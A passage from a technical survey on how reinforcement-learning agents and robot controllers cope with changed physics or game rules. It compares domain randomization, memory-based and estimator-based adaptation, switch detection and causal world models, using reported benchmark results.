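Wiping the memory changes nothing about the hand or the cube, so the slower flip shows that the memory had held something useful. Some of this may have been short-term information, such as how the cube was moving, rather than knowledge of the physics. The second test is more specific to knowledge of the physics. When the physics changed, the policy failed more often with its old memory than with an empty one, probably because it kept choosing actions that suited the old physics.

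The broken joint was harder to overcome. With a joint broken from the start, the policy improved over the whole trial but never did as well as with a healthy hand. It did slightly worse still when the joint broke partway through. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory may have "locked in" information about the healthy hand and become harder to change, or that the policy may have had less time with the broken joint. Wiping the memory when the joint breaks would help distinguish between these explanations.

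The training program sampled the physics once per episode, so the policy had not practiced with changes like these. It still recovered from them, at least partly.

The researchers put a rubber glove on the real hand, strapped fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked it with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several turns and flips under each condition, but they didn't measure how well it performed. They noticed that the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after struggling with one face for a while. They suspect that by then the policy's memory had lost information about how the cube moves during a flip.

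### Reading the memory

OpenAI's researchers had already read the size of a block from the memory of their 2018 policy. Akkaya and colleagues used small networks called probes to judge whether each of four parameters was above or below average, a task in which random guessing would be right half the time.

At the start of an episode the probes did little better than that. As the hand moved the object, their accuracy rose above 80% for cube size but stayed between 50% and 60% for cube mass. Size probably matters more for these tasks. The policy for turning a block retained more information about mass than the Rubik's cube policy, perhaps because it tosses the block around, while the Rubik's cube policy moves the cube slowly and deliberately.

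A finer probe predicted which of eight equal intervals contained the cube's size. Within five seconds, the probe's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits and then leveled off at 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely intervals. The researchers conclude that the policy stores only as much information as acting well requires.

Policies trained with wider randomization stored more. This table shows how accurately a probe judged the size of the block after 4.8 seconds, for four of the policies trained with automatically widened ranges:

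| Policy | Accuracy on block size |
|---|---|
| Small | 68% |
| Medium | 75% |
| Large | 79% |
| XL | 83% |

The policies trained on wider ranges of sizes had also trained for longer, so the range may not explain the whole increase. But the trend fits the theory, since a policy gains more by working out the size when sizes vary more in training.

### One network for 100,000 robots

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) applied this approach to walking and rolling on a much larger scale. A program generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied their joints, proportions, masses and motor properties. One network had to control them all without being given a description of each robot's body.

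Most walking policies use only a few tenths of a second of history. LocoFormer uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can look up stored past steps directly. In the configuration Liu and colleagues describe, information from up to 896 steps back, or about 18 seconds, can influence its actions.

The memory also persists after a fall. In each training episode, the robot could fall and restart as often as necessary for a random amount of time before a final trial. Because training maximized the reward over the whole episode, the policy could benefit later from what it learned from an early fall.

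The researchers tested the policy on simulated models of ten existing robots that it had never trained on. They scored it from 0 to 1 by the distance it covered toward a random goal.

| Policy | Mean score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| GRU trained the same way | 0.37 |
| Transformer told the robot's structure, with a short memory | 0.78 |
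| Specialist trained on the test robot | 0.99 |

A GRU, a network that compresses its history into a running summary, also has a memory. Its low score therefore shows that the type of network matters, as it did for AdA, but doesn't show how much memory contributes. The policy that was given the robot's structure could use only the last 64 steps. It did well on most robots but scored 0.07 on the TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles. LocoFormer scored 0.87 on that robot at first and 0.96 after practice, by far its largest gain. On average, practice added only 0.02, so LocoFormer did most of whatever adapting it needed within seconds.

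Practice mattered more outside the training range. Liu and colleagues doubled the randomization, put generated robots on rough ground and measured how long they stayed upright in a six-second test. All four body types lasted longer when they had more time to practice beforehand, so the memory helped in variants beyond those the policy had trained on.

### Locked wheels and shortened legs

The researchers also ran the policy on real robots and changed their bodies, in some cases while they were moving:

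- They locked the wheels of a rolling four-legged robot. It switched to walking, and when they unlocked the wheels, it went back to rolling.
- They locked one knee of a walking robot. It tipped forward, then shifted its weight back and walked on the other three legs after two or three seconds. The training robots had never had three legs.
- They cut off a robot's lower legs. It stepped in place at first, then found that it could move forward by swinging its thighs widely. The text says this took seven or eight seconds, though a caption says tens of seconds.
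- They ran a four-legged robot as a two-legged one with no ankle motors. It fell on the first attempt and walked stably on the third, using what its memory held from the earlier falls.

In the wheel test, the robot comes close to noticing a change in the everyday sense. When commands to the wheels stopped having their usual effect, it changed its gait within the same run. But these tests are demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues give no success rates for them. They also did not repeat the tests with the memory cleared, which would have shown how much the robot relied on its memory.

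The demonstrations also don't show that an agent learns to handle sudden changes just by training on many fixed bodies. Liu and colleagues mention that training included "heavy online perturbations", meaning disturbances during an episode. They don't list these disturbances, so we can't tell how closely any of them resembled a locked wheel or knee.

Training the policy took about 500 times as much computing as training a specialist for one robot. Divided among 100,000 robots, that is about a two-hundredth of a specialist's computing for each. But someone with a single robot would need the full 500 times as much, unless somebody else had already trained the policy.

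### Adaptation or robustness?

A policy can succeed on an unfamiliar body without adapting to it, because a good fixed strategy might also work there. One way to check is to remove the policy's access to its history and see whether it performs worse.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DexFormer*, generated 100 variants of each of three existing robot hand designs, with different finger lengths and weights, and trained one transformer to grasp objects in simulation with all 300. They tested it on the three original hands and 96 new variants. Given the last five observations, it succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 58.7% and 44.3% for two networks that keep a running summary of past observations.

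With only the current observation, the same transformer still succeeded 73.0% of the time, so most of its success didn't depend on the history. But a single observation already includes useful clues such as joint speeds, contact forces and the previous action. Adding the history raised success on the Allegro hand by about 17 percentage points, made little difference on the LEAP hand, and lowered success on the RAPID hand by almost 6 points.

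Zhang and colleagues also locked the hand's joints one at a time. No hand with a locked joint did better than the intact one, and locking a joint at the base of a finger or thumb hurt performance most. The policy succeeded more often when it had four seconds instead of two, which the researchers take as a sign of partial compensation, but extra time could also help a policy that doesn't adapt.

*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects more cleanly by testing the same frozen network with and without evidence. The evidence is up to 256 earlier steps, taken at random in the same environment. The network is a world model, so it predicts the results of actions instead of choosing them. In one environment, KeyDoor, an agent needs a key to open a door, and hidden rules change how it moves. For example, one rule rotates its movement commands, and another makes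 it bounce when it hits something.

The test environments combined familiar rules in new ways. Seeing 256 steps improved the network's accuracy, and this improvement was 75.7 percentage points larger with the largest training budget than with the smallest. In a second environment, it was 34.5 points larger. This is direct evidence that networks learn to use information about hidden rules and that more training strengthens this skill.

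Better predictions did not always lead to better actions. In the second environment, agents reached a goal less often at the largest training budgets, even though the training loss kept falling. The rules also stayed the same throughout each task, so all 256 steps remained valid evidence. If the rules had changed partway through, some of that evidence would have been wrong.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt through memory, focuses on whether agents can notice and adapt to change by themselves. An agent whose world changes has to decide which of its memories still apply. Run and Ding point out that the usual test, performance on new tasks, doesn't show whether an agent can recover after a change.

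### When the lock changes after the agent has learned it

A calculation with the locked door shows why it matters whether rules change during training episodes. Suppose the right key now opens the lock only 90% of the time, and the wrong key never does. The agent has to open the door repeatedly, and it has just succeeded with the yellow key.

If the rule never changed within a training episode, an ideal reasoner with this training concludes from this one success that the yellow key is right for the whole episode, because yellow could not have worked if blue were right. When the yellow key later fails, the reasoner attributes the failure to the unreliable lock. Ten failures in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion if yellow were still right, but the reasoner has learned no other explanation, so it will keep using the yellow key forever.

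Now suppose that in training, yellow gave way to blue with a probability of 1% before each attempt. After the success, the probability that blue is right at the next attempt is 0.01. If yellow then fails, Bayes' rule gives

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.09

because yellow always fails after a switch and fails 10% of the time otherwise. Another possible switch before the next attempt raises this to about 0.10. If yellow fails again, the result is

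0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53

Blue is now the better choice. The next table gives the probability that the lock has switched, for several switching rates in training:

| Chance of a switch before each attempt | After one failure | After two failures | After three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% | 53% | 92% |
| 10% | 53% | 93% | 99% |

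Since the right key is equally reliable in both cases, the agent should try blue as soon as the probability that blue is right passes 50%. That takes three failures if switches were rare in training, two if their rate was 1%, and one if they were common.

This works like a change detector that accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. At the 1% rate, the agent would also try blue after two chance failures in a row, which happen in 1% of pairs of attempts while yellow is still right. Training with switches may therefore build detection into the policy instead of making it unnecessary. Designers also set the detector's sensitivity when they choose how often the rule switches in training.

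The built-in detector handles only the changes it was trained on. If the lock started to need a green key, the agent would keep alternating between two keys that don't open it.

### Do real networks learn to detect switches?

Agents trained on many variants do learn to notice and adapt to change by themselves when the task is simple prediction. Genewein and colleagues trained several kinds of network on sequences of 256 zeros and ones. The probability of a one stayed constant for a while, then jumped to a new value at a time hidden from the network. The researchers compared the networks with exact Bayesian algorithms that account for all plausible switching times.

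In the best training runs, almost all the networks came close to these algorithms. After each jump, their forecasts moved quickly toward the new probability. When the jumps came at regular intervals, the networks learned to predict exactly when the next one would come.

The drawback of this precision is that the networks were no longer sure to predict as well as possible when the switching pattern in the test differed from the one in training. The key calculation gives a reason to expect this, since a network trained on rare switches would react slowly to frequent ones. For one of the training patterns, the networks that learned it best did worst on a different one. Predictions also got worse on sequences much longer than those in training, although the networks didn't break down.

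An agent trained without any switches can also do better than the calculation suggests. The calculation assumes an ideal reasoner that never forgets, whereas real memories are limited. *DADP* (2026) describes a policy that estimates the physics of its world from its most recent history alone. It learned to control a simulated two-legged walker with friction that stayed constant in each episode. The researchers then varied the friction during the test:

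| Friction during the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant, as in training | 4,100 |
| Rising steadily | 4,348 |
| Falling steadily | 4,105 |
| New random value every 50 steps | 4,194 |
| Jumping between low and high every 50 steps | 3,772 |

Only the repeated jumps lowered the score noticeably, by 8%. The policy uses only a short history, so outdated evidence can't distort its actions for long. The scores alone don't show how much of this performance comes from tracking friction, since a policy that ignored friction might also have walked well.

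*Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar result for teamwork. The agent trained with one partner per episode but could still adjust when its partner changed partway through an episode. In one of the two games, having adjusted to an earlier partner changed how it adapted to the next one.

These results and the recovery of OpenAI's hand show that an agent can sometimes adapt to changes it never trained on. Forgetting helps when the agent constantly gets new evidence, as it does about friction with every step. It helps less when evidence is rare or hard to get, because an agent that forgets quickly also loses information it still needs, such as which key worked a minute ago.

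Designers who want to train for changes within episodes can do so easily in a simulator. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, varied one physical parameter during each episode, for example by letting it drift, swing back and forth, or jump. They compared this with the usual practice of keeping it fixed, on three simulated tasks. These are the typical scores of policies that couldn't observe the parameter on two of them:

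| Task | Parameter fixed in each episode | Best schedule of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole of varying length | 410 | 463 |
| Driving a car with an off-center load | 104 | 592 |

The comparison is biased toward the changing parameters, because Mráz and Biedenkapp tried many schedules and report the best. It also doesn't test whether the policies could cope with a change during an episode, because the parameter stayed fixed in every test episode. The policies in this table received only the current state, so they had no record of earlier steps from which to detect a change. The experiment suggests that variation within episodes can make a policy more robust, which is different from teaching it to adapt.

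A policy that learns to detect changes still doesn't warn its operator. The robot with locked wheels started walking, but its output did not show that the wheels had failed. A probe like those that read cube size from the hand's memory might provide a warning, but Akkaya and colleagues used their probes to estimate fixed parameters and did not test whether one could detect a change.

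## How do randomized agents compare with agents built to adapt?

The agents in the previous section learned to adapt as a side effect of varied training. Engineers can also build adaptation in, usually by pairing an estimator, which works out the hidden physics from recent experience, with a policy that receives the estimate as an extra input. The true parameters are available in simulation, so the policy can practice with correct values and the estimator can learn to reproduce them. Like plain randomized agents, these agents train on randomized variants, but they use the variety to learn to estimate the physics and adjust to it.

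### What a plain randomized policy gives up

Ding (2021), in *Not Only Domain Randomization*, argued that randomization produces policies that work in a new environment but aren't optimal there, because training optimizes an average over many variants. Ding's alternative, Universal Policy with Embedding System Identification (UPESI), first trains a network to predict the result of each action, given a code of two or four numbers that summarizes the physics. The policy then trains with this code as an input. In a new environment, the program records some episodes and searches for the code that gives the most accurate predictions for them.

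The tests used two simulated tasks, balancing a double pendulum on a cart (five randomized parameters) and HalfCheetah (13 randomized parameters). Each method ran for ten episodes in each of ten random settings from within the training range. The plain randomized policy had no memory.

| Policy | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with fixed physics | 5,169 | 3,214 |
| Plain randomization | 2,791 | 7,594 |
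| Told the true parameters | 7,587 | 8,957 |
| Given estimates from five steps | 2,154 | 5,680 |
| UPESI | 7,304 | 8,052 |

On HalfCheetah, UPESI scored 6% higher than plain randomization, a small lead given the standard deviation of about 2,600 between episodes. On the pendulum it scored 2.6 times as high, but averaging over variants can't explain that gap, because the policy trained with fixed physics also had no memory and scored 5,169 on the same tests. Randomized training therefore failed to find a much better memoryless policy.

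The row for five-step estimates matters more for robots in use. The kind of policy that did best with the true parameters did worse than plain randomization when its estimates of them were poor. UPESI avoided this by collecting far more data, 1,000 episodes for each new pendulum and 100 for each new HalfCheetah, but that would take too long for a robot whose motor has just failed.

Agents that adapt can still lose much of their reward when they estimate hidden parameters poorly. Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, compared agents that estimate these parameters with an agent that knows them. They recorded the largest shortfall across a set of variants, as a percentage of the informed agent's reward. Across six simulated tasks, this worst-case shortfall averaged 42% for estimators with a running memory and 52% to 55% for estimators that saw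 only the last four steps. It was as low as 3% when only HalfCheetah's friction varied. The main comparison does not include a plain randomized policy, so it does not show whether ignoring the parameters would have been worse than estimating them.

### One driver for a hundred unfamiliar cars

Newer agents update their estimate while they act. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) train two networks at the same time. One, the expert, receives the features of the car it is driving and compresses them into a code. The other, the adapter, learns to reproduce this code from the last 50 steps, and only the adapter drives in tests. An older method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), trains the expert first and the adapter afterward.

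The researchers ranked about 500 cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 by how unusual their features were, such as mass, length and type of drive. They trained agents on the most typical 80% and held back the other 100 or so for testing. The score is the agent's lap time divided by that of the game's built-in driver in the same car, so lower is better. A car that never completes a lap counts as 2. The table shows averages over three training runs.

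| Agent | Grand Valley, familiar cars | Grand Valley, unseen cars | Nürburgring, familiar cars | Nürburgring, unseen cars | Catalunya, familiar cars | Catalunya, unseen cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.993 | 1.064 | 1.020 | 1.175 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
| Last 50 steps as input | 0.990 | 1.083 | 0.998 | 1.120 | 0.929 | 0.955 |
| RMA | 1.005 | 1.056 | 1.109 | 1.300 | 0.945 | 0.967 |
| SPARC | 1.000 | 1.049 | 1.025 | 1.120 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
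| Told the car's features | 0.988 | 1.135 | 0.980 | 1.118 | 0.928 | 1.135 |

In familiar cars, the randomized agent without memory averaged better than SPARC on all three tracks. In unseen cars, SPARC did better on two tracks and the agent without memory did better on the third.

SPARC's advantage on those two tracks came from finishing more often, and adaptation brought no clear gain in speed. SPARC completed laps with 98% of the unseen cars at Grand Valley and 89% at the Nürburgring, against 95% and 82% for the memoryless agent. If we leave out the cars that never finished, the memoryless agent was a little faster, with an average of about 1.016 against SPARC's 1.030 at Grand Valley. That comparison favors the memoryless agent, though, because SPARC's average includes more of the difficult cars.

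The agent that knew the car's features did best in familiar cars and worst in unseen ones on two of the tracks. Correct information probably doesn't help much when its values lie outside what the network has learned to use.

A second experiment varied one car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal in training and between 50% and 150% in the test. Outside the training range, SPARC completed laps in 99.9% of settings and the memoryless agent in 98.8%.

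The game's developers also updated its physics after the agents had trained. The share of unseen cars with which SPARC failed to finish was then below 5%, compared with about 10% for the agent that knew the car's features. SPARC's recent history could reflect the update, which those features did not describe.

### Falling back on caution

Estimates tend to be least reliable outside the training range, and a wrong estimate there can make a robot fall. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for the four-legged Unitree Go2 that becomes more cautious when its estimate is uncertain.

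The policy receives a code of eight numbers describing the physics. The designers reserve one code, eight zeros, for cautious behavior. During training, each simulated robot's policy alternates between receiving the code for the true physics and receiving the zeros. When it receives the zeros, an opponent network learns to push the robot in the most damaging direction.

After training, an estimator works out the code from the last 16 steps, about a third of a second. It makes eight estimates, each with a different random input. Training brings these estimates close together in familiar conditions, but they tend to spread out in unfamiliar ones. If v is their total variance, the policy receives

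code = α × (average estimate) + (1 − α) × (zeros), with α = exp(−β · max(v − δ, 0))

The researchers set δ so that 90% of variances in training conditions fall below it, and β so that α, the weight given to the estimate, drops to 0.01 at the 99th percentile. If these two percentiles are 1 and 2, the policy relies fully on the estimate at a variance of 1 or less, gives it half weight at 1.15, and gives it a tenth at 1.5. With these settings, about 1% of moments in training conditions are false alarms that trigger almost full caution.

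Training took place on flat ground, with between 1 kilogram less and 3 kilograms more than the normal mass. The milder tests added 6 kilograms, a 5-degree slope, 5-centimeter bumps or a locked back hip. The harder ones added 9 kilograms, a 10-degree slope, 10-centimeter bumps or a randomly chosen locked joint. Only the load was a parameter that training had varied, so the rest were unlisted changes. These are the scores in simulation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

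| Agent | Training range | Milder changes | Harder changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Adaptive only | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Robust only | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM, always trusting the estimate | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| GRAM, regimes not mixed within an episode | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Separate adaptive and robust policies with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

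Queeney and colleagues don't specify whether the plain randomized agent received any history. Its scores nearly match the adaptive agent's, so adaptation alone helped very little, even within the training range. Training against an opponent helped a lot with the harder changes but lowered performance in the training range. GRAM kept most of the improvement on harder changes and most of the performance in the training range.

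Mixing the two regimes within episodes contributed much more to GRAM's robustness than its uncertainty measure did. The uncertainty measure added only about 0.03 on the harder changes, compared with a variant that always used its estimate. Two separately trained policies with a switch between them did no better than the adaptive policy alone.

When the researchers extended the training range for the load to 9 kilograms, the adaptive agent did best at that load and the robust one was too cautious. So which of the two carried 9 kilograms better depended on whether they had trained with loads that heavy.

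On the real robot, Queeney and colleagues compared three agents but left out plain randomization. Each had five attempts at walking 6 meters in each of seven conditions. In the four easier ones all of them always arrived, GRAM in 8.2 seconds on average, the robust agent in 8.7 and the adaptive one in 9.4. The three harder ones were a 9-kilogram load, a slippery whiteboard and a ramp ending on foam:

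| Agent | Successes in harder conditions |
|---|---|
| GRAM | 15 of 15 |
| Robust only | 12 of 15 |
| Adaptive only | 2 of 15 |

The difference between GRAM and the robust agent could be chance, but the adaptive agent clearly did worse. Many of its failures came just as conditions changed, such as on the first step onto the foam. The robust agent failed three times, but otherwise its wide gait got it across. An operator could also watch α for a warning, which the policies in the previous section didn't provide.

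### Widening the range only when necessary

Uncertainty-Aware RL, from Danesh and colleagues, uses disagreement among an ensemble of critics to decide, before deployment, whether the training range is wide enough. The critics are networks that predict the return the policy will earn.

1. The program trains the policy and critics on a narrow range of variants. An extra penalty pushes the critics to disagree on data from a ring of variants just outside it.
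2. Engineers record the real robot while a safe default controller operates it, and measure how much the critics disagree on these recordings.
3. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold taken from familiar simulations, the program adds the ring to the training range, creates a new ring outside it, and trains further.
4. Once the disagreement falls below the threshold, the engineers deploy the policy.

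For ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, a range of 1 kilogram above or below the normal mass failed this check, and a range of 3 kilograms passed. The simulator's default was 5 kilograms. Using the policy that passed, the real robot completed all its 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and terrazzo, including tests with a 3-kilogram load. But the researchers did not report testing the rejected policy, or one trained on the default range, on the real robot, so the trials don't show that the check prevented a failure or that the 3-kilogram range led to better walking than the default.

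In simulation, ANYmal's return was practically the same with this method as with ordinary PPO. The method's advantages over plain randomization are a rule for when to stop widening the range and, sometimes, faster training. Danesh and colleagues found that it needed statistically significantly fewer training samples than methods that trained on the final range from the start in 35% of 45 comparisons.

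Disagreement among the critics can also signal a change during operation. When the researchers raised HalfCheetah's friction from 0.5 to 0.8 partway through an episode, disagreement jumped above the alarm threshold, which didn't happen with three other methods. The alarm doesn't change the policy's behavior, so someone still has to decide what to do.

Low disagreement among the critics doesn't prove that conditions are familiar, because they may agree by coincidence. If disagreement stays high no matter how far the range grows, the real difference may be something the designers never varied. In that case, Danesh and colleagues recommend stopping and revising the randomization or the recordings.

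### Where a plain policy keeps up

Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025), in *PrivilegedDreamer*, added an estimator of hidden parameters to DreamerV2, a method that learns a world model and has a memory. They compared it with several others, including SAC, which in its standard form has no memory. All of them trained for 2 million steps on the same randomized tasks. Two of the tasks gave opposite results:

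| Agent | Throwing a ball | Sorting by weight |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 946 | 75 |
| DreamerV2 | 706 | 168 |
| PrivilegedDreamer | 789 | 555 |

In the sorting task, a robot arm has to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right, so an agent that doesn't know the mass can't choose the correct side. In throwing, the ball's mass affects its flight, but the goal stays in the same place. SAC may also lead in throwing because it learns that task better than DreamerV2, regardless of adaptation. DreamerV2 had a memory and still did poorly at sorting without the estimator, so a memory doesn't guarantee adaptation.

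In the 2018 tests by Packer and colleagues, the memory-based method RL² found no working policy on most tasks. Grooten and colleagues used two of the same simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and added a two-legged walker. They varied the wind in training and tested over a range twice as wide. These are the average returns outside the training range, over five training runs:

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
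|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5,725 | 1,274 | 2,496 |
| Last 50 steps as input | 8,760 | 1,367 | 1,535 |
| SPARC | 10,018 | 1,348 | 2,528 |

Newer designs have overcome the problem RL² had, in the sense that agents that use their history can now learn such tasks, and LocoFormer's transformer did far better than an older type of memory network trained the same way. But agents with memory still don't consistently do better than those without it. The differences on Hopper are within the margin of error, SPARC only matched the memoryless agent on the walker, and giving the walker's policy its history without further guidance made it much worse. The wind tests also don't repeat the parameter changes from 2018.

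### When each approach pays off

An agent can reasonably learn from its first mistake if that mistake does little harm. In the gridworld, suppose the agent loses one point per episode for the extra effort of fetching both keys. An agent that remembers which key works can instead try yellow first, with a 20% chance of making one mistake and losing c points. Over ten episodes under the same rule, an agent that prepares for both keys loses 10 points, while one that adapts loses 0.2 × c on average. Adapting is better as long as a mistake loses the agent fewer than 50 points. If a wrong key breaks the lock for good, the agent should carry both.

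How quickly an agent can gather evidence also matters. Friction affects every step, so a walking robot can often estimate it within a second, but UPESI needed hundreds of episodes. Even if it scored zero while collecting them, its higher scores afterward would make up for the loss in about 620 further episodes on the pendulum and 1,660 on HalfCheetah, provided the physics stayed the same for that long. The robot on the ramp had to keep its balance on its first step onto the foam, before it had any evidence of how foam behaves.

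Adaptation helps more when the variants require different actions. Most typical cars respond well enough to similar steering and braking, which may be why the memoryless driver did about as well as SPARC. In sorting by weight, there is no useful compromise between the actions that different weights require.

An agent can combine the two approaches if it has a safe fallback. A walking robot can spread its legs, which helps with both heavy loads and slippery floors, and return to its normal gait when its estimate of the conditions becomes reliable. Other tasks may have no cautious action that still gets the job done. A robot arm that can't estimate an object's weight can put it down and call a person, but a drone in a sudden gust can't stop and wait for help.

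## Can covering rule variants anticipate changes nobody listed?

GRAM falls back on a cautious gait that helps a robot handle many physical changes, but a similar fallback rarely exists for rule changes. To prepare an agent for a new rule through training, designers must either have listed that rule or hope that practice with other rules carries over.

### A million rule sets and one missing rule

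Suppose a game has 20 rules with two settings each, such as whether the yellow or the blue key opens the door, and whether lava is deadly or harmless. There are 20 ways to change one rule of the standard game and 190 ways to change two. In all, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rule sets. Each added rule doubles the total, so 40 rules give more than a trillion.

Now suppose the designers overlooked a 21st rule, that the agent needs only one command to pick up a key. NovGrid includes a change that makes the agent repeat the command. Adding this rule gives 2,097,152 rule sets, and an agent trained on all of the original million has met only the half in which the 21st rule is unchanged. More training doesn't help, because the program never draws a variant from the other half.

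Balloch's dissertation grants that robustness is easy to add, but objects that it often covers only limited changes. In complex environments, making an agent robust enough that it needn't adapt may take an intractable amount of data, time and computing. Balloch finds adaptation attractive because it doesn't depend on the type of change and lets an agent permanently alter its behavior to suit the new world, while a robust agent relies on what it can already do. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* similarly argues that machines for open worlds must detect, characterize and adapt to "structurally unexpected" changes.

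The number of rule sets is the weaker part of this case. Balloch doesn't estimate how much training would be enough, and a million rule sets is not many by current standards, since AdA's larger training pool held 25 billion tasks. The missing rule is a more serious problem because more computing won't add it to the list.

### Why an agent may not need every combination

Rules often share structure. If each of the 20 rules affects a separate part of the game, an agent can learn 20 small tests, one for each rule, instead of a million strategies. Eight well-chosen rule sets are enough to include every pair of rules in all four combinations of their settings. A network might memorize eight rule sets, as agents memorized 100 CoinRun levels, so training would need many more, though not necessarily the full million.

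Panayiotou and Simsek found something similar with their frozen lakes. The agent that received distances to the goal became much more robust even when training varied only one feature of the lake, such as the holes or the goal, as long as changes to that feature were among those that hurt performance most. This is evidence only about changes in layout, though, because the rule that holes are deadly never changed.

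Variety may also teach habits useful beyond the listed rules, such as trying something else after a failure and repeating whatever worked. AdA learned to do this in tasks with hidden rules. An agent with these habits might try a green key after yellow and blue had failed, even if green had never worked before.

Varied training can just as easily teach an agent to give up too early. If repeating a failed command never helped under any of the 20 rules, the agent learns not to repeat one, and it will do badly when picking up a key takes two commands. XLand's agent walked into a chasm for a similar reason, because it had trained only in worlds without traps.

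Researchers who work on open-ended learning keep adding new tasks during training. An agent that trains on a fixed set of tasks eventually masters them and has nothing more to learn. If each new task is unlike the earlier ones but still learnable, old solutions stop being enough and the agent has to become good at learning. A rule change after deployment is then another new task for it to learn. Stooke and colleagues built XLand's training around this idea, changing the tasks as the agent improved so that it would not stop learning.

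This argument requires an unlimited supply of tasks, but XLand's generator, for example, can only produce rules that its language can express. Letting a language model write the games loosens this limit, since its games can contain rules that no designer specified. Even so, an agent will have encountered only a finite number of rules by the time it is deployed. The argument gives a reason to expect the agent to acquire some general skill at handling surprises, but only tests with rules from outside the generator can show how much.

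### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent able to cope with a very wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model describes what influences what, and therefore what happens if someone changes something.

Matching patterns isn't enough to prepare an agent for change. Suppose that in training, the sign beside the door always shows the color of the key that works. This could be because a caretaker paints the sign to match the lock, or because the sign is an electronic control that sets the lock. If a vandal changes the sign, the agent should ignore it in the first case and follow it in the second. But as long as nobody interferes, both cases produce the same training data. To choose correctly, the agent needs other evidence, such as training variants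 in which someone did change the sign.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. In a simple version, suppose there is no sign, the yellow key works with an unknown probability p, and the agent picks one key and earns a point if it works. We tell the agent that, with probability q, someone has swapped the lock for one that takes the blue key. Yellow now works with probability (1 − q)p, so an agent that chooses perfectly switches to blue when this falls below one half. If we raise q gradually and the agent switches at q = 0.375, then 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.8.

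We can infer less from an imperfect agent. If its choices can score up to 0.1 points below the best choice, an agent in the same world might switch anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, so our estimate of p could fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the agent's regret when that regret is small. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

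The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent does well after every "local" change to the environment's variables, and after random mixtures of such changes. A local change sets or shifts a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others.
- The agent knows what has changed. An agent that copes without this information could simply ignore it, so the result applies to that agent too. But the theorem doesn't explain how an agent would find out about a change.
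- The agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its reward. Classifying a patient's risk fits this description, but walking to a door and unlocking it does not. This excludes ordinary Markov decision processes, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to them.
- The set of variables stays the same, and so does the goal.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training on many variants will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn the model if its training data fit several causal structures equally well. A model of 20 rules also needn't include a 21st, because the theorem covers only variables whose changes the agent already handles well.

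The theorem also doesn't distinguish between inferring the best response to a change and having covered that change in training. "Learning a causal model" here means that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's policy. An agent that only looked up its decisions in a table listing the best one for every possible change would qualify.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue goals. It also shows that the result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of each action, since these can be optimal without learning how their actions change the world.

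### Changes hidden from the designers

Researchers usually choose the changes they test their own agents on, so those changes are not really unanticipated. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried to prevent this in its SAIL-ON program, which ran from 2019 to 2023. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page describes the program as motivated by conditions that troops face, such as surprise moves by an adversary, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain.

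In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) describe ten teams that built agents and six that built the tests, with a "firewall" between the two groups. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and a pole-balancing task. By the end, every agent had to handle eight types of change, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. For example, rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, a player who captures a piece might also lose one, or captured pieces might return after a delay.

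In each trial, an agent played a series of games, and at an unannounced point the evaluators made a change that lasted for the rest of the trial. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) gives the example of a 40-game tournament in which the change applies from the tenth game onward. Agents also had to signal when they were confident that something had changed. For comparison, the evaluators ran a baseline agent trained only on the unchanged domain.

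Monopoly suits tests of rule changes because many families play it by their own house rules. According to Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, people who know the game usually adjust easily, but even a small rule change can make a trained agent play catastrophically badly. They propose an agent that keeps an explicit graph of the rules, looks for changes in it, and retrains by playing imagined games under the new rules.

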